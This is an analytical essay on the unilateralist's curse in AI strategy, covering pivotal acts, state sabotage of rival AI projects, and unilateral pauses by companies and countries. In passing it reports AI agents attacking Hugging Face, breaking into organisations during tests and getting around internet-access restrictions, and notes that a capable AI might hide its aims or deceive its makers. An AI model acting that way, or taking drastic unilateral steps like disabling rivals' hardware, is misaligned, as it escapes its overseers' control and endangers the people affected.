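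His examples support this conclusion to different degrees. Schindler and Tubman were resisting people who wanted to kill or enslave others, so the problem was not an honest disagreement about the common good. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about the Pentagon Papers, because many of the officials who kept them secret were involved in the conduct that the papers exposed. Semmelweis comes closer to the model, since other doctors also wanted their patients to live, but he could try handwashing in his own clinic and watch the results. Petrov prevented a possible nuclear war by declining to confirm an attack, and whether he counts as acting alone or as refusing to act depends on which response is treated as the default.

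Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, especially if the successes were rare but spectacular. This makes a list of heroes poor evidence, but it doesn't show that unilateral action did more harm than good overall, because a few enormous successes could outweigh many small failures. They also suggest considering a wider electorate, which might have supported Ellsberg, but he could hardly have asked the public without revealing the secret.

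In their most important reply, Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm. If fear of authority once kept people from acting when they should have, the curse could have helped by pushing them toward action, depending on how strong the fear was. They suggest that scientists before the Enlightenment were probably too deferential, especially to the Church, but that science now rewards originality and being first, so the curse might do more harm today. They also accept that the principle of conformity would make matters worse in a group that is still too reluctant to act.

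Hornbein's argument is stronger for an employee who would go to prison for leaking a model than for a founder whose investors and friends reward bold action, because the employee already has a strong reason to hold back and the founder has very little. This holds as long as the employee's doubts come from fear of punishment and not from evidence that the leak would be harmful. The argument also supports dissent in speech more than in action. One commenter on the post feared that too much concern with the curse would discourage people from questioning the group, and advised readers to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

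Defenders of conformity reply that new technology makes history a poor guide. A commenter on Hornbein's post argues that the inventor of the machine gun mostly affected its timing, because someone else would soon have made it, whereas an individual might determine the outcome when an invention could end humanity or secure its future. Another commenter objects that people in every age could have claimed that their time was different. The objection is fair, but Hornbein himself accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution.

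Armstrong supports the reply with the example of leaded petrol. In the 1920s, governments had little capacity to detect or control pollution, so nothing prevented the designer's misjudgment from causing a public health disaster. He also mentions experiments that alter flu viruses. Supporters of these experiments relied on general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge and on ordinary safety reviews, which researchers had designed for common problems and which could easily miss a small chance of a pandemic.

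A favourable record is especially weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose that one in every thousand drastic steps with a new technology would cause an irreversible disaster. After 500 such steps, the chance that no disaster had happened would still be 61%, and observers might conclude that mavericks were safe. Someone considering a step that could do that much damage therefore can't rely on the examples of Ellsberg or Semmelweis. Their successes are better evidence for steps that resemble theirs, such as exposing wrongdoing or testing an unpopular idea on a small scale.

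## Forcibly stopping other AI developers

Someone who is sure that another developer will soon build a catastrophic AI may decide that holding back is not enough and somebody must stop the other developer by force. An AI company could try this with its own most advanced system, and a government with spies, hackers or missiles. Each would rely on its own estimate of how dangerous the rival project is and how soon it will succeed.

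### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, originally used the term "pivotal act" for any action that would make a large positive difference a billion years later. This could include stopping other developers, or copying the minds of careful researchers into fast computers so that they could do a thousand years of thinking about alignment in a short time. People now use the term mainly for an act by which one project stops all the others. The best-known example is having an AI melt the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. Defenders of the idea offer this example to illustrate how much power such an act would take, not as a plan.

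The argument for a pivotal act starts from the claim that AI beyond human level could kill everyone unless its makers align it very carefully. If the first developer to build such an AI safely lets the others continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one later. The first developer should therefore use its AI to stop them. Belief in a fast takeoff makes this argument more persuasive. A lead of a few months would matter little if progress were gradual, but it could put the leader far ahead of everyone else if AI went from human level to far above it in that time. A fast takeoff would also leave little time to persuade governments to act before the next project caught up.

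Advocates usually want to use the weakest AI that could stop other developers, because they expect a limited system to be easier to align than a superintelligence. Critics doubt that a limited system would be enough. If a company destroyed the world's chips, governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the factories. To prevent that, the company would need an AI that could hold off every army and, in effect, govern the world. Aligning that AI might be as hard as aligning a superintelligence.

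Paul Christiano thinks the search for one decisive "pivotal act" gives people an unrealistic picture of the future and of what AI companies should do. In his view, aligned AI can reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI could do, and by taking the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. Defenders of pivotal acts reply that small differences in growth rates compound, so one system could still pull away from the rest. But it is hard to outgrow the rest of the world for long, because the fastest way to grow is to trade, and trading partners grow too. The disagreement is partly about takeoff speed, since gradual protection works only if it has time to build up.

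### Harm from the intention

In 2022 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argued that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company with such a plan would have to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, and other institutions would become reluctant to work with it. As employees left for other jobs, rivals would learn of the plan, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder to avoid losing. If the company built a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them.

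Critch agrees that superhuman AI could cause extinction and that somebody must prevent reckless projects from finishing, but he denies that the leading developer has to do this itself. Well before that developer could carry out a pivotal act, it would probably have other surprising capabilities. It could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and those people could then help bring about regulation. Critch also thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies are not the ones who plan to use them. An AI that recommended or carried out an attack on other projects might also be deceiving its makers.

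The main reply is that demonstrations often fail to produce regulation. Governments have not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though everyone understands what a plague is and nobody makes a fortune from the research. One defender of pivotal acts argued that acting alone would be far easier than getting the major governments to act together. Critch answered that this ignored the preparations, which would spread fear and panic among other laboratories and institutions before the act took place. The defender replied that aiming to act alone was still orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for how others would react. Neither side has measured these chances. But the estimate favouring unilateral action is a private judgment about a drastic step, and the curse makes such judgments the least reliable.

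Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, finds Critch's and Christiano's criticism justified but incomplete. She says critics tend to assume a slow takeoff with several competing projects. She asks what would be the most cooperative thing for a project to do if it could build aligned AI, takeoff were fast, and a joint international project were impossible.

She proposes that the project commit in advance to ensuring that nobody regrets supporting it or failing to oppose it. It would obey international law, compensate people whose livelihoods it disrupted, and avoid upsetting the balance of power. It could break the law only when this was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. For example, it could sabotage a laboratory that was about to release a deadly AI if neither the laboratory nor the authorities would listen in time.

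These commitments would give rivals less to fear, but the exception leaves the most dangerous decision to the project's own judgment. Several projects with the same sincere commitments could each decide that the exception applied, and the one with the most alarming estimate would act first. Another participant in the discussion suggested choosing an act that would work only if takeoff was fast and would otherwise fail harmlessly. If a project could find such an act, a mistaken forecast would do little harm. Destroying other people's hardware does not meet this condition, because it does the same damage whether or not the forecast is right.

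### Does the power to act prove that takeoff is fast?

Some defenders accept that nobody should found a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but think that a project that discovers it can carry one out should do so. They argue that if a company finds it can build an AI that could stop every competitor, this is strong evidence that powerful AI has arrived, that progress has been fast, that regulation has failed to prevent it, and that other developers are probably close behind.

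An AI's success in disabling rival projects would not show that it was about to far surpass human ability. It might succeed because it had spent a month finding flaws in widely used software, which would make it a very good hacker. A project might also overrate its system, and it would then conclude that takeoff was imminent just as confidently as a project that was right.

Suppose that only one in a hundred leading projects has a system capable of a pivotal act. A test always identifies such a system, but gives a positive result for 5% of the others. A project with a positive result should be only 17% confident that its system is capable. If ten projects without such a system run the test, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets a positive result. These figures are illustrative, but as long as the ability is rare, many of the projects that believe they have it will be wrong.

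One defender asked whether there was any reason to expect projects to be systematically biased when comparing the risks of acting and waiting. Even without such a bias, the unilateralist's curse means that the project that acts will tend to be the one that most overrates its system's power, its alignment or the danger from rivals. Errors about power and alignment may also occur together, since a system capable enough to stop every competitor may be capable enough to hide its aims from its makers.

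If outside evaluators ran a separate test of the same accuracy, with independent errors, a second positive result would raise the project's confidence that its system was powerful from 17% to 80%. It would not show whether using the system would do good. Still, a project that claims a decisive lead has less excuse for skipping the second test, because its lead should give it time.

### Sabotage as deterrence

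Governments already have some of the means to stop an AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using these means as a system of deterrence. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so rivals have reason to disable the project in either case. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that the great powers are already in it.

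The proposal describes responses that escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to agree on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial services. They hope the threat of sabotage would discourage such bids and give states a reason to accept verification, which would gradually replace the threat.

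The temptation to strike first has precedents in the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The logic is that of a declining state that prefers to fight while it still can.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence also give rivals a reason to attack. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in capability, since rivals could otherwise keep pace or intervene. A government that races because it expects such a leap must therefore assume that a well-informed rival expects it too and may risk a limited attack to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face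 a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that nobody raced and will race only if it thinks others will. Verifying that nobody is racing could therefore be enough to stop them. In Tan's model of deployment, by contrast, each rival prefers to move first whatever the other does.

### The argument with RAND

Within weeks, three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state would lose roughly as much by giving up its project as by having a rival sabotage it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

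Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, so threatening to stop it is self-defence. They add that the threat is useful even if it does not end the project. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous methods if it knew which ones would provoke sabotage. They also argue that the dangers the critics describe come from the race itself, because poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards miscalculated attacks even without the proposal.

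Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that governments will become more accepting of efforts to disrupt a rival's project as they come to see the danger, but this does not show that the proposal would help. Greater acceptance would make a justified attack easier, but it would also remove one restraint on a frightened government that had misread the evidence.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three RAND researchers has since argued that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think modern AI development is easy to disrupt, because it depends on enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security. If nobody believes the threat, it will not prevent a race, but the state that made it may still feel obliged to act.

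As an alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, proposes making the AI sector more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Resilience could reduce the pressure to strike, because an attacker would gain less by hitting a project that could recover, and a state that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to prevent it by any means.

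### How a state would know

The United States, China and Russia could probably all carry out serious sabotage. A few other states have capable hackers or long-range missiles. More states could interfere covertly than could attack many data centres, and the number could grow, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make cyberattacks easier. They also write that a state should expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". This is a unilateralist situation because any rival could spoil a project alone, so the most frightened government decides whether sabotage happens.

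That government would have to judge how close its rival was to takeoff. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, explains why this is difficult. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but progress also depends on algorithms, which are harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 with a model that needed far less hardware than they expected. Research is spread over many companies and sites, and governments might release false information about their own progress. Spying can cause a crisis, because the victim cannot easily tell whether the spy wants to monitor the project or steal it.

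Arnold gives the example of an American government that sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. American sabotage could then lead to retaliation over a threat that never existed. The opposite mistake would be to miss a new method that gave China superintelligence first. If a state believes missing a real threat would end its independence, it will tolerate many false alarms. Its rival can work this out, and may attack early because it expects to be attacked.

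Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This may be true of a single, isolated government programme, but it is less convincing if a takeoff begins inside companies that also sell chatbots and run them on the same chips.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest watching for fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could set an earlier threshold if necessary. But the further a project is from takeoff, the more it looks like ordinary research, so states that expect a faster takeoff will have to act on weaker evidence.

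A rough calculation illustrates the risk of false alarms. Suppose three states watch a rival's project, and in each year that the project is harmless, each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is about to take off. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 27% in a year and 79% over five years. If sabotage required two of the three to agree, the chance of a false alarm triggering it would fall to 3% in a year and 13% over five. But the states would also miss more real threats. If each had an 80% chance of recognising a real bid for dominance, at least one would recognise it 99% of the time, but two or more would do so only 90% of the time.

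Now suppose that there is a 5% chance in any year that the project is about to take off. A single state that became alarmed should be only 30% confident that it was right. Even if this were its last chance to act, it should attack only if a needless attack would do less than about two fifths as much harm as a justified one would prevent. A war between nuclear powers could easily do more harm than that. If a second state independently became alarmed too, both should be 77% confident.

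These numbers are all invented, and real alarms would not be independent, because every government would see the same chip purchases and the same boasts by company leaders. A joint decision would therefore prevent fewer mistakes, but it would still give each government a chance to learn what the others knew. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as one way to make their system more stable, and these would suit the problem better than a threat that each state can carry out alone.

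### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A state that leads in AI can also try to reduce the fear that would provoke an attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained overwhelming power. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that states cannot trust their rivals on this point. Patell and Guest object that such claims overlook the possibility that states could deliberately build trust.

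Because promises are easy to make, a state has to back them with some sacrifice, such as spending money in advance. This often shows that a government is serious, but it works badly here. In an invented example, avoiding a war is worth 50 to a restrained state and 150 to an aggressive one, because peace would also allow the aggressive state to finish its AI and gain another 100 by dominating its rivals. If either state could prevent the war by giving up 40 now, both would do it, and their rivals would learn nothing. If preventing the war required giving up 60, only the aggressive state would do it.

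A cost that depends on later behaviour works better. Suppose the state hands over a deposit of 120, which it loses only if it attacks. A restrained state eventually loses nothing, and an aggressive state no longer has a reason to attack, since it would lose 120 to gain 100. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They call this speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

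Powerful AI makes every such commitment harder to believe. A country that had become many times richer might hardly notice the loss of its deposit, and one with overwhelming military power might take it back by force. Its intentions could also change if new leaders came to office or the old ones found that they liked being dominant. Public promises become less credible too, because a state that no longer needs other countries has less reason to care about its reputation with them.

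The strongest way to reassure rivals would be to make domination impossible, for example by building AI that could not or would not help with it. But rivals would have to verify this for every American system they knew about, and verify that no others existed. Inventions from ordinary research might also have military uses, and nobody can yet make an AI reliably refuse certain requests, let alone guarantee that its successors will.

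Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several weaker measures, including regular diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over secret weapons programmes and first strikes. They warn that new rules for AI weapons could backfire by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

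Modest reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack because an adversary is uncertain about so much. For illustration, it might see a 30% chance that AI can provide overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the adversary's independence. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of losing independence this way. If a preventive war were sure to succeed and one twentieth as bad as losing independence, the adversary would have reason to attack whenever that chance exceeded 5%. Reassurance that halved only the last of the three chances would reduce the total to 3%, which is below that threshold.

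A government's efforts could still fail because of what its companies say. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as part of American state power. A foreign government that heard an American company discussing pivotal acts might mistake this for national policy. Critch's objection would then apply to armed states as well as rival companies.

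### Few actors with poor information

The small number of actors gives some protection from the curse. Perhaps half a dozen companies might one day be able to carry out a pivotal act, and not many more states than that could seriously damage a rival's AI programme. In the basic model with five actors, the chance that at least one takes a step whose true value V is −3 is only 0.7%.

But that figure assumes fairly accurate estimates. If secrecy and uncertainty about takeoff made the typical error three times as large, the five actors would take the same disastrous step 58% of the time. Verification and outside evaluation may therefore do more good than appeals to caution, because high stakes alone do not prevent disaster when the people deciding lack good information.

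A government may honestly fear a takeoff and also welcome the chance to weaken a competitor. If that private advantage were worth 1 on the model's scale, each of five governments would have an even chance of taking a harmful step with V at −1, and at least one would do so 97% of the time. Fear of retaliation has the opposite effect, and earlier figures showed how strongly a private loss can restrain an actor. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as an advantage of their system that sabotage can deter even when nobody can trace it. But for a state that has misjudged its rival, the risk of the victim tracing the attack may be the only remaining reason not to launch it.

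Better information would stop a government that was honestly mistaken about a rival's project, but not one that mainly wanted to keep the rival weak. Outsiders may be unable to tell which kind they are dealing with. A government that offers to end its sabotage in exchange for inspections, and accepts the same inspections at home, gives some evidence that it is acting out of fear of the project.

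## Companies, employees and countries that stop alone

An actor that fears an AI race can stop its own work and hope that others follow. This requires no force, but it might let someone less careful take the lead. In the autumn of 2026, people who largely agreed that AI could be catastrophic argued over whether stopping alone was a duty or a mistake.

### The case for staying in front

The writer Scott Alexander argues against stopping alone in his post *Against SURA*. He uses SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to mean the view that stopping is the only ethical course, even with no plan for what happens if the race continues. On this view, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on. Its employees should resign, including those who work on safety and those who think their company is better than its competitors. A country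 should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects another country to race ahead.

Alexander supports a pause that everyone joins. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on his blog, a supporter of a verified agreement with China keeps explaining that both sides would pause, while an opponent keeps attacking the idea of pausing alone. Alexander calls pursuing a global pause Plan A and considers it the best option, but he thinks it will probably fail, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C.

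Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises the fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and concentrate on making one system safe. They release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

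The strength of Alexander's argument is that it covers the case where a global pause never comes. The race would then continue without the companies most likely to use a lead to work on safety, whose presence is the fallback if there is no pause. If most of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on that fallback, an act that ruins it to make a global pause slightly more likely does more harm than good.

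Resignations could have a similar effect inside a company. Suppose that training a dangerous model has a true value of −1 in the model of the curse, and that everyone who estimates its value below −1 resigns. If five of the remaining employees decide by majority vote, they will wrongly approve the training 19% of the time, compared with 3% for five people drawn from the original staff. Companies seldom let employees make such decisions, but worried staff can influence decisions informally.

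Amodei gives another reason to stay near the front, a "Race to the Top" in which a company's good practices push its rivals to improve. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though a less powerful one. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

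### Why the critics would stop anyway

Mowshowitz agrees that many of the good outcomes may come without a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he says one more person or company stopping would not have the same effect as all the careful ones stopping. If they all stopped, the fallback would collapse. One more resignation, with a public explanation, might help both plans by making governments and the remaining companies take the danger more seriously.

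He also thinks that advice for a movement doesn't have to suit each of its members. In his view, the world should pursue a global pause and prepare in case it fails, but some people can stop and raise the alarm while others stay and work on safety. Mowshowitz adds the moral objection that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build it anyway.

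Buterin's main objection is that anyone can use the reasoning behind Plan C. He draws on Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which praised logical debate because, unlike violence, it favours people who are right. A race to superintelligence, like violence, works equally well for either side. He thinks Plan C is the same in practice as openly nationalist plans to win the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and should get there first.

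This is close to the unilateralist's curse, because several developers can each sincerely believe that they are the most careful, and all of them will then race. A defender of Alexander could answer that some companies really are more careful than others. They probably are, but someone other than the companies should then decide which is the most careful. If outside evaluators made that choice and the other developers stopped, Buterin's objection would be much weaker. But the others would have to accept the choice, and getting them to do so would be nearly as hard as getting them to accept a pause.

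### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that Alexander responded to a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he defends a limited unilateral pause that can end.

1. One leading company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, announces that it has stopped research aimed at making AI more capable. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or small-scale capability research as well.
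2. The company defines the pause for itself. It can fit the rules to its existing teams and projects, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with every rival. It offers to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and make it more compatible with what they do.
3. The company moves its staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them.
4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

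The plan answers much of Alexander's objection, because the careful company does not leave the race for good. It keeps its staff and its income from existing products, and uses some of its lead for alignment research. Irving also notes that Alexander acknowledges, deep in his post, that he is arguing against a stronger version of stopping than some people propose.

Under Irving's plan for a conditional pause, one company stops before it knows what the others will do. Leaders have often said something different, that they would stop if everyone else did. In *Special Report*, Shapira replays a January 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every company and country joined. He replied, "I think so", but said that coordination was hard. Several companies could hold this position indefinitely while all of them kept training.

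Irving doesn't think a conditional pause is necessarily easier to get than a simple one. A company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has stopped. A rival that has stopped will certainly announce it, and one that hasn't has a 40% chance of falsely announcing that it has. After hearing the announcement, the company should be only 71% confident that the rival has stopped. If an inspection would expose 90% of false announcements and the rival passed, the company should be 96% confident.

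A company that wants to resume may also read unclear evidence in its own favour. Rivals may use the trial period to catch up while promising to negotiate. These are reasons to keep the trial short and to decide in advance what would count as rivals following.

### Three premises

The two sides disagree about how likely others are to follow, how much a careful company's lead is worth, and how hard alignment is. A simple calculation shows how these premises interact. Let g be the chance that AI turns out well after a global pause. Let a be the chance if there is no global pause and the careful company stays in front, and b the chance if that company drops out while others race. The chance of a global pause is m if the company continues, and stopping raises it by d. Stopping is then better when

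d(g − b) > (1 − m)(a − b)

The left side is the benefit of making a global pause more likely. The right side is the harm from losing the careful leader whenever there would have been no global pause. The next table uses illustrative values of 95% for g and 10% for m.

| Chance of a good outcome if the careful company leads | Chance if it drops out | Rise in the chance of a global pause that would justify stopping |
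|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 51 percentage points |
| 80% | 77% | 15 points |
| 30% | 20% | 12 points |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points |

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) used the figures in the top row to explain why stopping alone could be a bad bet, and with those figures it would be. The figures in the second row are just as optimistic about alignment, but they make stopping a much better bet because the leader is only slightly safer than the company that would replace it. Someone can therefore believe that AI will probably go well and still favour stopping.

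Alexander is fairly optimistic about alignment. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, he put the overall risk of catastrophe at 25% and gave a very good version of the fallback at least a 90% chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution within a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks temporary fixes might hold long enough for AI to take over alignment research, but he also thinks the method might not work, the companies might carry it out badly, or people might use well-aligned AI in ways that still end in disaster.

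Nobody has good evidence for the value of d. Alexander thinks stopping might make a global pause less likely, in which case giving up even a small lead would not be justified. Mowshowitz expects stopping to make a global pause more likely. Amodei's experience with recruits suggests that companies copy rivals' practices when those practices help them hire, but a company that copied a pause would be giving something up.

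A conditional pause can be justified by a smaller increase in the chance of a global pause, because the company can resume its work if nobody follows. In the top row, if a trial pause that nobody followed would lose a tenth of the lead's value, it would need to raise the chance of a global pause by only 11 points instead of 51. If it would lose half the lead's value, it would need to raise the chance by 36 points. A company three months ahead would use up about half of its lead by stopping all its research for six weeks, so even a conditional pause could be a large sacrifice in a close race.

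### What companies and employees have done

Anthropic's policies make its willingness to pause depend on its rivals. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Anthropic later pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. The author called this a promise that the company would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse.

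The pauses that summer had other causes. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

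These companies were repairing their own systems. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that did not depend on its rivals' behaviour. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The episodes show that a leading developer can stop part of its work and start again, but they are little evidence of whether one company's pause would persuade another to stop. A rival could see such a pause as proof that the company had been careless, and conclude that it did not need to pause too.

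Jacob Coxon came closer to what advocates of stopping recommend when he resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly warned about the race. He later pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. In *The Curve Bends You*, an account of an AI conference that autumn, Mowshowitz credits Coxon, the Hugging Face attack and related events with alarming lab staff and alerting the public and Washington. These events came so close together that nobody can say how much the resignation achieved by itself.

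Resigning as a warning also makes more sense for some employees than for others. When a researcher who makes models more capable leaves, the company slows down a little. A safety researcher might have caught a dangerous fault by staying, so their warning has to do more good to justify leaving. They can make up for some of this loss by continuing safety work elsewhere, if they don't need access to unreleased models to do it.

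On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to give itself time to improve its alignment work and better protect the model against theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial when American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

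Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei presented these actions as first steps towards rules he wants to apply to every company, so they were partly meant to influence other companies. But the delay did not depend on what Anthropic's rivals did.

The effect on the race may be small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, mainly because other research would continue. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, because it would slow each turn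 of the feedback loop. The model is uncertain, but its results are a reason to judge a pause by which work stops as well as by how long it lasts.

Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that the pause is real. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin, and that the company decides when its security is good enough. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public.

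The best evidence that something changed is the prospectus Anthropic issued before it sold shares to the public in November. In it, the company told investors that it had delayed a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, so even the sceptical blogger believes that Anthropic moved some date. But he notes that the company presented the delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership.

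It is also hard to judge how far a delay sets a developer back. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic was still at or near the front in November. This suggests that a developer can recover from a delay of a few months, although withholding a finished model from customers is easier than stopping work on its successor.

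### When a country stops and its rival does not

A country has more to lose than a company if a hostile rival wins the race. It could still gain by stopping alone if close competition is what makes both sides careless. Let h be the chance that the country would win if both raced, and let w be the value to it of a safe victory by its rival. Its own safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the risk of catastrophe is x when both race and y when the rival continues alone, stopping is better when

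(1 − y)w > (1 − x)(h + (1 − h)w)

Suppose the country has a 70% chance of winning. If its withdrawal would cut the risk from 50% to 20%, it should stop as long as a safe victory by its rival would be worth at least 54% as much as its own. If the risk would fall only from 20% to 10%, the rival's victory would have to be worth at least 85% as much. If the rival would be just as reckless without competition, stopping would never help, because the country would face the same danger with no chance of winning.

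Unlike in Tan's model, where the danger was the same whoever deployed first, the danger in this illustration depends on how a rival behaves when the pressure eases. People who expect China's leaders to use the extra time for safety should therefore be more willing to stop than people who expect them to use it for military advantage, even if both groups fear AI equally.

A partial slowdown could make things worse. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that if the United States slows down without a firm international agreement, it narrows its lead over its rival and leaves both countries less room to be careful later. He also thinks that people's willingness to pause is limited, and that a pause would achieve more when AI is closer to the dangerous level. He would view a binding agreement supported by all the great powers differently.

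Lifland accepts that the American lead is too short to make AI safe, but concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible. He and his colleagues expect the safety work to take many years, while Amodei puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, too large a gap for careful domestic management to close. They want the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and would then have it try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

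This is Irving's conditional pause applied to a country. If China continued at its usual pace, the United States could use a nine-month lead to stop completely for three months and still be six months ahead. That might be long enough to start negotiations but hardly long enough to finish them. Shulman's concern would then be justified, because the United States would have used up a third of its lead and might find it harder to win support for another pause. Lifland would have to answer that waiting for a better moment is risky because takeoff could come first.

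### Which choice is the drastic one?

For a frontier developer, building a system able to overpower humanity is a far more drastic step than pausing, which mainly affects the company's own investors, staff and customers. Yet people usually see stopping as the bolder choice.

The curse also applies more to racing than to pausing, since one developer can create the danger without the others but cannot remove it without them. Well-meaning developers will probably pause too rarely, because the company that pauses bears most of the losses while everyone shares the benefit.

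Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Amodei's strategy. He argues that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic encourages others both to follow the example and to race. If Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate, he thinks the example isn't worth the added racing. Amodei could answer that the other companies would race anyway, and that may be true of some of them. But he admits that leading accelerates the field, so the extra speed has to count against the decision to lead.

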